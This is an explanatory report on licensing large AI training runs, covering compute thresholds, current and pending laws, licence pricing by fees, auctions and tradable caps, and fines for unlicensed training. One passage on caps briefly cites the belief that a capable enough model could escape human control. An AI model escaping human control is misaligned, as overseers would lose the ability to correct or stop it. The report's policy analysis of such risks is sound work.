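# Licences to Train Frontier AI Models: Price, Penalties and Detection

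## What is a licence to train a large AI model?

A training licence is official permission to carry out a training run above a set size. It would cover frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most product regulation begins when a company sells something, but a training licence would apply before the model exists. Proposals differ widely on what form the licence would take. Some would grant one to every developer who meets safety conditions, while others would fix the number of licences and let developers trade them. Some engineers have also designed chips that would not run very large jobs without a digital licence.

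### Training runs and compute thresholds

A model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During a training run, many chips work for weeks or months to adjust those numbers in response to data. The total computing work is the model's training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Its example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips for ten weeks. Real runs need more chip-weeks because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

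A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The case for counting compute rests partly on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and the size of its prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Compute also has practical advantages. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, that the calculation takes little work, and that a cloud provider can confirm it without learning how the model works. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms. The need for hardware probably matters most for a licensing scheme. Nobody can carry out 10^25 FLOP in a few months without thousands of specialised chips, and somebody has to make, sell, house and power them.

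Compute is still a crude proxy for risk, because some models above any threshold will be harmless and some below it will be dangerous. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach the same level of capability, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it takes about 20 months to grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the two thresholds that most laws and bills use.

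There is also a dispute about whether to count work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. This work can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and a recital of the EU's AI Act suggests including it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They argue that scaling laws describe performance as a function of the main run's compute, so there is no empirical basis for a rule about the total. They also argue that the total would be impractical to measure, because the same model is fine-tuned many times, often by other companies. Finally, they say that including fine-tuning would make little difference, since it usually takes around 1% of the main run's compute. That last point holds only while the share stays small. If the rule ignored later stages, a developer could move much of the work into them and keep a very capable model below the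 threshold.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, and that tests of the finished model should determine which safeguards it needs. A training licence relies more on the threshold, because the developer applies before there is a model to test. The regulator can judge only the planned compute, the developer's safety plan and its record. Heim and Koessler still accept precautionary measures based on compute, provided the regulator can lift them later if they prove unnecessary.

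A threshold can also be set in dollars instead of FLOP. The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would cover systems that pass a revenue test and cost over $100 million in computing to train at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more FLOP, so the amount of computing needed to reach this threshold rises without anyone amending it, unlike a threshold set in FLOP.

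### Approvals, tradable permits and hardware licences

**Approval.** Most people who call for licensing mean something like a driving licence, which anyone who passes the test can get. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes three licences of this kind. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present a plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. Cloud providers and data centres with more than 10^17 FLOP/s of capacity would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Products built on a licensed model would need an application licence, granted automatically if the product adds no significant capability.

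The two thresholds are reasonably consistent. A site with exactly 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 320 A100 chips, would need just over three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so any single site that could finish a licensable run sooner would need a licence of its own. The framework sets no limit on the number of training licences and makes no provision for selling them.

Under a system of **tradable permits**, the authority caps the number of licences, or the total compute they allow, in a given period, and holders may sell their permits. Emissions permits and fishing quotas work this way, and some proposals would extend the method to AI training.

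The cap creates the scarcity price. Suppose six developers each want to carry out one large run this year and, after allowing for the burden of compliance, would pay at most $900 million, $700 million, $500 million, $300 million, $200 million and $100 million for permission (the figures are invented). If the authority approves everyone who meets its conditions, all six pay the fee and go ahead, and none has a reason to buy a licence from another. If it issues only three permits, and nobody can train without one, the price settles between $300 million and $500 million, because the fourth developer would also bid at a lower price and the third would rather sell at a higher one. If it issues seven permits, one more than the developers want, the price drops to zero even though the runs are as valuable as before.

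Approval licences can become scarce in practice, for example if an understaffed regulator processes only three applications a year. But they have no market price if developers cannot sell them. The scarcity instead delays developers who are still waiting and gives an advantage to those already approved.

**Hardware licences.** Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, use "license" to mean a piece of cryptographic data. In their design, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, which handles everything that passes between the chip and the outside world. These processors keep signed records of their chips' work and can combine them to calculate how much compute has gone into a particular model. They could then block any operation that would take a run past a threshold, unless the owner holds a valid licence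 signed by the authority, which might issue it after an audit. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can optionally disable the chip permanently.

The licence would expire after a set time, and the authority would revoke it by declining to renew it. Petrie and colleagues regard this as the only reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but could not get a renewal by blocking messages. After the licence lapsed, a baseline set of rules could still allow small clusters and workloads approved in advance. The design could also require signatures from several governments before a large run went ahead.

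None of this exists as a finished product. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but they list unsolved technical problems and expect early versions may have to compromise on security. They also describe a loophole in which a developer trains several smaller networks, each under the limit, and combines them into one larger system, though probably with some loss of performance.

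A hardware licence is best understood as a way to enforce either of the other arrangements. The authority could sign one for every developer who passes an audit, or only for developers who hold one of a limited number of permits. The licence would have a scarcity price only in the second case. A working device prevents unlicensed training runs on chips fitted with it, whereas a fine can only discourage them. For all other chips, the authority still has to find unlicensed runs and punish the developers.

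### Permission to train in current law and pending bills

As of early December 2026, a developer in the European Union or the United States does not need a licence to start a training run of any size. Where the law imposes any duty, it is to notify, report or submit to checks.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. As Heim and Koessler explain, the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Unlike a provider that has notified the Commission, an applicant for a licence must wait for approval, which may be refused.

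US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, also relied on reporting. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training, report how they protected the trained models' parameters, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In June 2026 he ordered an arrangement under which developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The accord he signed with technology executives in September is also voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according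 to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get permission before training a model.

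Several proposals in Congress would go further. Reporters often describe them all as licensing, but they differ in who would need the licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a published framework but not yet a bill, would require AI companies themselves to hold a charter, renewable every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charter fees would fund the new regulator. Such fees cover administrative costs and do not reflect any scarcity of charters.

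Other bills would license the release of a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing before the deployment of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Under such rules, a company could train any model without approval but would risk never being able to sell it.

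The bill closest to a training licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. It would also halt all training and fine-tuning of advanced systems below that level, generally defined as those of at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard reports that both versions of the bill are in committee. During the pause, the cap would in effect be zero, and no developer could pay to exceed it.

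Accounts differ on whether firms would need approval to develop a model after the pause, or only to deploy it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions approval only for deployment. But Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorisation both to develop and to distribute a qualifying model, and Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) describes a permit process for work on advanced AI. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary the sponsors issued before introducing the bill, promises "model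 review processes" for both development and deployment, but doesn't make clear whether development would need approval. Submitting a plan would amount to applying for a training licence if the department could reject it, but would be closer to notification if the department could only receive it.

None of these accounts describes a cap on the number of approvals or a right to sell an approval. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the prospects of some of these bills. But AP notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

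### The quantities in a licensing scheme

Seven quantities describe the choice between buying a licence and training without one.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P | Licence price | What a developer pays for a licence, at auction or from another holder |
| V | Value of the run | What the run is worth to the developer beyond its best lawful alternative, before licence, compliance and concealment costs |
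| K | Compliance cost | What a licensed developer bears besides the price, such as tests, security and delay |
| E | Concealment cost | The extra cost of carrying out a run so that nobody notices it |
| q | Detection probability | The chance that the authorities find, prove and punish an unlicensed run |
| F | Fine | The money a caught developer must pay |
| L | Forfeiture loss | What a caught developer loses besides the fine, such as the right to use or sell the model |

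The value of the run, V, is the extra profit the developer would earn from a model above the threshold compared with a smaller one below it. If the large model would earn $1 billion and the smaller one $600 million, V is $400 million. The detection probability is the chance that officials both discover the run and prove it in court, because a developer who is only suspected escapes the penalty.

The penalty is the fine plus the forfeiture loss, F + L. Forfeiture may well be the larger part. ControlAI's proposed regulator could delete a developer's systems and withdraw its licences, and Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would allow forfeiture of intellectual property and other assets. A developer deciding whether to break the rule has to consider the expected penalty, q(F + L), where q is the chance of being punished. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, a $200 million fine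 and a forfeiture loss of $600 million, the expected penalty is $200 million.

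## How could such licences be priced?

Suppose the authority catches every unlicensed run and the penalty is heavy enough to stop anyone from attempting one. The price a developer pays for a licence then depends on how much its run is worth and how the authority allocates licences. If developers could evade the rules, some would stop buying licences and the price would fall. The authority could charge an administrative fee, charge for the harm it expects a run to cause, auction a fixed number of licences, or give away a fixed number and let the holders trade them. Economists developed much of this theory for pollution, and the few proposals that apply it to AI rarely name a price.

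### Charging a fee

A regulator that spends $120 million a year on six applications could cover its costs with an administrative fee of $20 million for each. That would deter almost nobody from a run worth billions, but it would also do little for safety. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes the fees that US nuclear operators paid for government indemnity. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running it more carefully. A training fee charged per FLOP would likewise encourage smaller runs without rewarding better safeguards.

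A Pigouvian fee, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the expected harm an activity does to others. Suppose six developers would pay at most $6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 billion for a licence (the figures in this and later examples are invented). Each amount is the value of the run minus the compliance cost, V − K. If the authority expects every run to do $3.5 billion of harm and charges that much, three developers pay and train, and the other three stay below the threshold. The authority doesn't need to know what each run is worth, because developers reveal whether it is worth the fee by paying or declining. But it must estimate the harm, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base an estimate on.

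Trout tries to get around this with a fee that developers would pay for every training run above a threshold. The fee would be a compulsory premium for government cover against disasters too large for private insurers. A government agency would put a value on the damage from various disasters, then survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The scale of fees would stay fixed until the next survey, perhaps a year later. Only developers who had answered the last survey could train a new frontier model. Trout accepts the description "Pigouvian tax" for the scheme.

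Developers would gain by understating the risk, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most others to be honest earn the most by being honest too. The agency could also ignore a developer's own estimates when calculating that developer's fee, and it would fine respondents who colluded.

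The method may well produce candid answers, but candid experts can still be wrong about events that have never happened, and small differences in their estimates can change how many developers train. If they put the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 0.05% per run, the fee is $2.5 billion and four of the six developers train. At 0.09%, the fee is $4.5 billion and only two train. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more empirical testing. For human extinction, there is no sensible dollar figure to multiply the probability by.

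Timing causes another difficulty. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models the danger from AI as having two parts, one that comes with each gain in capability and one that builds up each month a model of that capability is in use. A fee at the start of training can cover the first part directly, but the agency has to guess how long developers will use the model to cover the second. Gan also cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

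### Auctioning a fixed number

In an auction, the authority chooses the number of licences and the bids determine the price. Suppose it offers three licences to the same six developers, each of which wants one. The three highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid, which is $3 billion. The authority collects $9 billion, and the winners keep gains of $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion.

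Under this rule, a developer that wants a single licence can't do better than bid its full value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the developer with the $4 billion run bid only $2.5 billion, it would lose the licence and miss out on a gain of $1 billion. If winners paid their own bids instead, each developer would try to guess the others' bids and would bid less than its full value.

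The price falls as the authority issues more licences:

| Licences issued | Price of each | Revenue | Value of the runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | $8 billion | $11 billion |
| 3 | $3 billion | $9 billion | $15 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | $8 billion | $18 billion |
| 5 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | $21 billion |

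Revenue is highest when three licences are issued, regardless of how much harm the training runs do. A government that came to depend on the money would have a reason to issue three even if the right number were one or five.

Changes in demand affect the price only if they change the highest losing bid. If a technical advance doubles the value of every run, the price of each of the three licences rises to $6 billion. If a seventh developer arrives and is willing to pay $3.5 billion, it doesn't win a licence, but its bid raises the price to $3.5 billion. If the most valuable run becomes worth $10 billion instead of $6 billion, the price doesn't change. The licence price is therefore a poor guide to how much the leading developer stands to gain from training.

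Compliance costs that are the same for every developer reduce the authority's revenue but not the winners' gains. If new safety tests cost each developer $1 billion, every bid falls by $1 billion, which lowers the price by the same amount and leaves the three winners' gains unchanged.

In the 1990s, governments began to auction parts of the radio spectrum that they had previously allocated directly, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025). The article is about a market for computing capacity, but the spectrum precedent fits training licences better, because a spectrum licence is also a permission that the state keeps scarce.

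### Giving licences away

If the authority gives its three licences away, trade can still lead to the same three runs. Suppose the recipients are the developers whose runs are worth $5 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion. The last two sell their licences to the developers with the $6 billion and $4 billion runs, at a price between $3 billion and $4 billion. But the authority receives nothing, and two companies that never meant to train make at least $3 billion each.

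A developer that keeps a free licence gives up the price it could have sold it for. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) has a model that shows this clearly, although its proposal covers inference, the computing a finished model does to answer users. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they think a cap on development would damage research.

In their model, a company's performance improves with the amount of computing x, but at a diminishing rate that depends on a constant k. Each unit of computing costs a, and the company adds computing until another unit is worth only what it costs, which gives x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). A permit price of b raises the cost of a unit to a + b, so the company chooses x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a permit price of 0.01 reduces computing from 10 units to about 7. The size of the company's free allocation doesn't affect how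 much computing it uses, only how many permits it buys or sells. The model takes the permit price as given, so it can't predict what price a particular cap would produce.

Bornstein and Bedi describe two common ways to divide free permits, one of which is grandfathering, where each company receives permits for a fraction of its past use. For training licences, this would reward the developers that had trained the largest models. It would also give any developer that expected the scheme a reason to train more before the baseline period ended.

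They prefer benchmarking, which sets a company's allocation by multiplying its output by an efficiency standard and an adjustment factor. They define output as the FLOP a company uses, and the standard as the power needed per FLOP. A company that exactly meets the standard, with no adjustment, therefore gets permits for as much computing as it already does, and its allocation grows as it does more. Benchmarking rewards efficient companies, which can sell their surplus permits, but it doesn't set the firm cap on total computing that an authority would need to limit dangerous training runs.

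The case for free allocation is mostly political. Bornstein and Bedi fear that AI companies would relocate to avoid paying for permits, as emissions regulators fear that factories will. Free permits also make established companies more likely to accept a scheme, but they give those companies a valuable asset.

### Fixing the price or the number

If the authority knew what every run was worth, charging $3.5 billion for a licence would have the same outcome as issuing three licences. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows why the choice matters when the authority doesn't know. The paper is about regulation in general, where the regulator can't observe firms' costs. For training licences, the equivalent cost is the profit a developer gives up by not training.

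A fee fixes the price and lets the number of runs vary. A cap fixes the number and lets the price vary. The six developers would respond as follows if the authority had misjudged demand:

| Actual bids | Fee of $3.5 billion | Cap of three licences |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high as expected | Five runs | Three runs, price $6 billion |
| As expected | Three runs | Three runs, price $3 billion |
| Half as high as expected | No runs | Three runs, price $1.5 billion |

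Whether the fee or the cap works better depends on the harm that runs do. Suppose every run does $3.5 billion of harm, however many there are. The fee then gives the right result whether bids double or halve, because a run goes ahead only if it is worth more than the harm it does. When bids double, the cap blocks two runs that are together worth $10 billion and would have done $7 billion of harm. When bids halve, it permits three runs that are together worth $7.5 billion and do $10.5 billion of harm.

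Suppose instead that the first three runs do $1 billion of harm each and every further run does $20 billion. When bids double, the fee lets through two extra runs that are together worth $10 billion but do $40 billion of harm. The cap prevents this net loss of $30 billion. When bids halve, the fee stops three runs that are worth more than the harm they would do, whereas the cap allows them.

Weitzman's result gives the exact comparison when value and harm change at a steady rate. Let d be the amount by which the value of an additional run falls with each run, and h the amount by which its harm rises. The average advantage of a fee over a cap is σ²(d − h)/(2d²), where σ² is the variance of the authority's error about the bids, so the fee is better if d is larger than h and the cap is better if h is larger. In the six-developer example d is $1 billion, so the authority should prefer a cap if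 each additional run does over $1 billion more harm than the one before.

Many people who want training licences believe that harm rises steeply beyond some level of compute, because a capable enough model could escape human control. If they are right, then by Weitzman's argument a cap is better than a fee. A cap is also better if demand and danger tend to rise together. That seems likely for AI, because the same advance could make a large model both more profitable and more dangerous. Under a fee, developers would then carry out the most training runs when each run was most harmful. Selling extra licences whenever the price passed a ceiling, a common safeguard against price spikes, would cause the same problem.

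A cap doesn't help much if the authority misjudges where the steep part begins and sets the cap too high. The danger may also depend more on the size of the largest run than on the number of runs or their total compute. Permits for 3 × 10^27 FLOP could cover thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP or a single run thirty times as large. If the single run is the dangerous one, the authority also needs a limit on the size of any one run, which developers can't exceed by buying more permits.

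### Permits for runs, FLOP or chips

The simplest unit to price is the training run. The authority can count runs easily, but a developer that pays per run has a strong incentive to make each one as large as possible. It would also be unclear whether restarting a failed run required a second licence.

Charging by the FLOP removes the incentive to inflate each run. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 opinion piece by Christoph for the World Economic Forum, proposes permits of this kind. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, and would cap the total compute available for them in each period. Developers could trade the permits, and the regulator would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties. Auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that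 lack them.

Christoph would also weight permits by risk. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards, and a multiplier would raise or lower the number of permits the developer needed. At a price of $10 million per 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $1 billion with a multiplier of 1, $2 billion with a multiplier of 2, and $500 million with a multiplier of 0.5. A developer could thus save up to $1.5 billion by improving its safeguards, whereas a flat price per FLOP wouldn't reward the improvement.

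But with the multiplier, the cap no longer fixes the total amount of training. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, the same stock of permits would cover twice as much training. That is reasonable only if the evaluators can tell, before the model exists, that its risk per FLOP has halved. If they are too generous, the effect is the same as issuing more permits.

Christoph admits that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. Their incentive to do so depends on how the authority charges. If a run that crosses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs permits for all its compute, a developer that just crosses it owes about $1 billion. Charging only for compute above the threshold removes this jump, but a developer could still avoid a $1 billion bill by splitting a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in half. Giving each developer one exemption per year, instead of one per run, would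 reduce the gain from splitting.

A price per FLOP also encourages developers to get more capability from each FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi welcome this effect and cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found more efficient methods when US export controls restricted its access to chips. For a safety regulator this effect is a problem, because models become more capable under an unchanged cap. Trout would therefore charge for "effective compute", the number of FLOP multiplied by an official estimate of how efficient current algorithms are. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26. The estimate would be hard to make and large sums would depend on it, so developers would surely dispute it.

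A third possibility is to sell permits for hardware. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a scenario offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to cap the production of computing hardware and robots. Governments sell production permits to the highest bidder, and citizens receive the revenue as a dividend. Companies can trade the permits freely. In the scenario, a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 in 2032.

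Plan A's permits are the most developed example of a scarcity price in the AI literature, but they cover hardware, not training. Under the plan, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), training takes place in monitored data centres under a capability limit that both countries raise together. A company that bought more hardware permits could build more chips but would have no right to train a model above the limit. The plan uses a market to allocate hardware and a fixed rule to control the most dangerous models, which fits the worry about single large runs. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the plan might later need permits for ordinary consumer chips too, if production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels.

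Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat Plan A's permits as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. They add that the permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies have to buy them before they build. The two are equivalent for the distribution of income, which is the paper's subject, but not for safety, because a tax, unlike a cap, sets no limit on the amount of hardware.

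### A market with few bidders

Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and a market that small is easy to manipulate. This is mainly a problem for caps, because under a fee the authority sells a licence to anyone who pays, so nobody can shut out a rival by buying up the supply.

Suppose the developer with the $6 billion run buys a second licence and leaves it unused. To win it, the company has to outbid the developer with the $4 billion run, whose losing bid then sets the price at $4 billion. The company pays $4 billion for the idle licence and $1 billion more than before for the one it uses, so hoarding is profitable if the rival's absence is worth more than $5 billion. That is a lot in most industries, but perhaps not in one where investors expect the leader to take most of the market.

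Large buyers can also push the price down. If one company owned the three most valuable runs and bid honestly, it would pay $3 billion for each of three licences and gain $6 billion. If it instead gave up the $4 billion run and bid for only two licences, the price would fall to $2 billion and it would gain $7 billion. The third licence would go to a less valuable run, and the authority would collect $6 billion instead of $9 billion.

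Even without manipulation, an auction favours companies that already have money. A developer that wins a licence can train a better model, earn more from it and bid higher next time. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that poorly designed controls on compute could centralise power, and Bornstein and Bedi argue that the cost of computing has already turned frontier AI into an oligopoly.

The critic Séb Krier objects more broadly that under Plan A a small elite would cap compute and create "state-administered scarcity rents". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan would spread power among more companies and countries than are at the frontier today, and that anyone could check the regulators' reasoning because the evidence would be public. Public evidence would make favouritism easier to spot, but it wouldn't remove the rents, which any binding cap creates. A state that paid its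 citizens out of permit revenue would also have a large stake in keeping those rents.

The usual remedies restrict what holders can do with their licences. A holding limit, such as one licence per company per year, would prevent both manipulations. But it would also stop a company from carrying out two valuable runs in the same year, and the authority would have to watch for subsidiaries and partners that bid on a company's behalf. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme has a milder remedy, which lets the regulator reduce the free allocation of a company that behaves monopolistically.

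Hoarding is more expensive if licences expire after a year, because a company that wants to keep a rival out has to pay for an idle licence every year. Emissions schemes often let companies save unused permits, and Bornstein and Bedi would allow this for inference. But saved training licences could allow a burst of very large runs in a single year, which the cap is meant to prevent if harm rises steeply with compute. If unused licences are cancelled, however, a company could carry out a pointless run just above the threshold to avoid losing its licence.

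The authority could also reserve licences for newcomers. Suppose the three developers with the highest bids are established companies and the other three are new. If one of the three licences is open only to newcomers, the developer with the $3 billion run wins it for $2 billion, and two of the established companies win the others for $4 billion each. The total value of the runs falls by $1 billion, because a $3 billion run replaces a $4 billion one, but revenue rises from $9 billion to $10 billion, because the three established companies now compete for only two licences. The authority would have to forbid the newcomer from reselling its licence to an established company, which would pay more than $3 billion for it.

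## Must the penalty for an unlicensed run match the licence price?

The right penalty would match the licence price only by coincidence. A developer that trains without a licence saves the licence price and the cost of compliance, but it has to pay for secrecy and may lose the model if it is caught. The fine has to make up the difference, and it must be larger if the chance of punishment is small. If the developer couldn't have bought a licence at all, the price is no guide to what it gains by evading. Most of the theory comes from the general economics of crime and regulation. The relevant formal models of AI companies are about unsafe development and the copying of rivals' models, not licences.

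### The smallest sufficient fine

In the standard model, from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. The expected utility of an offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. For a developer that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to Y − pf. For an unlicensed run, Y is V − E, the value of the run minus the cost of concealing it, and f is F + L.

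The developer therefore compares two amounts:

- Buying a licence yields V − P − K.
- Training without a licence yields V − E − q(F + L).

V appears in both and cancels out, so the developer buys if

P + K ≤ E + q(F + L).

The left side is the cost of obeying the rule and the right side is the expected cost of breaking it. Solving for F gives the smallest sufficient fine:

F = (P + K − E)/q − L.

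This penalty equals the licence price if detection is certain and K, E and L are all zero. Otherwise the two match only by chance. Solving the same condition for P gives the most a developer will pay for a licence.

Suppose a licence costs $2 billion, compliance costs $500 million, concealment costs $300 million, and a caught developer forfeits $4 billion (again, the figures are invented). Evasion saves $2.2 billion. If the chance of punishment is 0.3, the penalty must be at least $7.3 billion. Forfeiture accounts for $4 billion, so the fine must be about $3.3 billion. If the chance is only 0.1, the penalty must be $22 billion and the fine $18 billion. At 0.6, a penalty of $3.7 billion is enough, so forfeiture deters the developer without any fine. The fine would equal the licence price only if the chance of punishment happened to be about 0.37.

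Other policies also change the fine required by the formula. At a detection probability of 0.3, every extra $100 million of compliance cost adds about $333 million to the required fine, so a regulator that introduces stricter safety tests must raise the penalty or catch more offenders. Making a run $100 million more expensive to hide lowers the required fine by the same amount.

For a developer that cares only about average profit, a 30% chance of losing $7.3 billion is as bad as a 10% chance of losing $22 billion. Inspections are expensive and raising a fine costs little, so Becker's model seems to imply that the state should inspect rarely and set enormous fines. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give an example in which the state could replace a $4,000 fine and a 25% chance of detection with a $10,000 fine and a 10% chance. The state can keep saving money this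 way until the fine reaches the most that the offender can pay.

Becker's model also assumes that the authority will keep inspecting as often as it promised. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, an inspector who looks only at immediate results stops checking a site once it seems safe, and so doesn't notice when it becomes risky again. An inspector who also values information keeps checking, and violations fall. But this benefit disappears if potential offenders see the same inspection data and can work out how closely the inspector is watching. An AI authority would be watching a few sophisticated companies, which might be able to work this out. Deterrence depends on the probability of punishment, q, that the developer expects when it plans the run. If inspections lapse after a few quiet years,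 a fine calculated for a q of 0.3 will be too small.

### A developer that cannot get a licence

Now suppose the authority refuses to license a developer whose run is worth $10 billion. Its lawful alternative is to stay below the threshold, which yields zero because V already measures the gain over that alternative. Training without a licence still yields V − E − q(F + L). To deter this developer, the fine must therefore be at least

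F = (V − E)/q − L.

At a detection probability of 0.3, that is 9.7/0.3 − 4, or about $28.3 billion. The gap between the two developers is large at every detection probability:

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the developer can buy a licence | Fine needed if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $18 billion | $93 billion |
| 0.3 | $3.3 billion | $28.3 billion |
| 0.6 | None | $12.2 billion |
| 0.9 | None | $6.8 billion |

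A $3.3 billion fine would barely deter the developer that was refused a licence, and would in effect let it buy permission anyway. Its expected penalty would be $2.2 billion and its expected profit $7.5 billion, the same profit it would have earned with a licence.

This problem arises only for some developers without a licence. A developer whose run is worth $2.4 billion won't pay $2.5 billion for a licence and compliance, but it would gain only $2.1 billion by evading, less than the $2.2 billion a licence holder would save by doing the same. A penalty large enough to deter the buyers therefore also deters everyone who finds the price too high. It fails against developers that would pay the price but aren't allowed to, perhaps because they failed a safety review, reached a holding limit, or planned a run larger than any licence permits. During a complete pause, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar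 bill, every developer is in this position.

Most licensing proposals for AI are systems of approvals, under which the price is even less useful for setting the penalty. The developer most likely to evade is one whose application failed, and it stands to gain $9.7 billion. If the only charge is an administrative fee of $20 million, evasion saves $220 million in the example above, and at a detection probability of 0.3 a penalty of about $730 million would match that saving. A $4 billion forfeiture would far exceed that penalty but would still be too small to deter the rejected developer.

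The authority could fine refused applicants more than companies that never applied, but then a developer that expected a refusal would do better not to apply. It is simpler to set one penalty high enough to deter the developer with the most to gain. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of fault-based rules, under which people who meet a standard pay nothing, suggests that a high penalty would not discourage activity excessively, because anyone can avoid it by complying. A licensed developer has no reason to care whether the fine for unlicensed training is $3 billion or $30 billion, provided the authority never punishes it by mistake.

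### Penalties based on gain, harm or a prohibition

The formulas so far base the penalty on what the developer gains. This spares the authority from estimating the danger from the run, but it does need to know V, which the developer has an incentive to understate. If the authority thinks the $10 billion run is worth $9 billion, it sets the fine at $25 billion. The expected penalty is then $8.7 billion, and the developer comes out $1 billion ahead.

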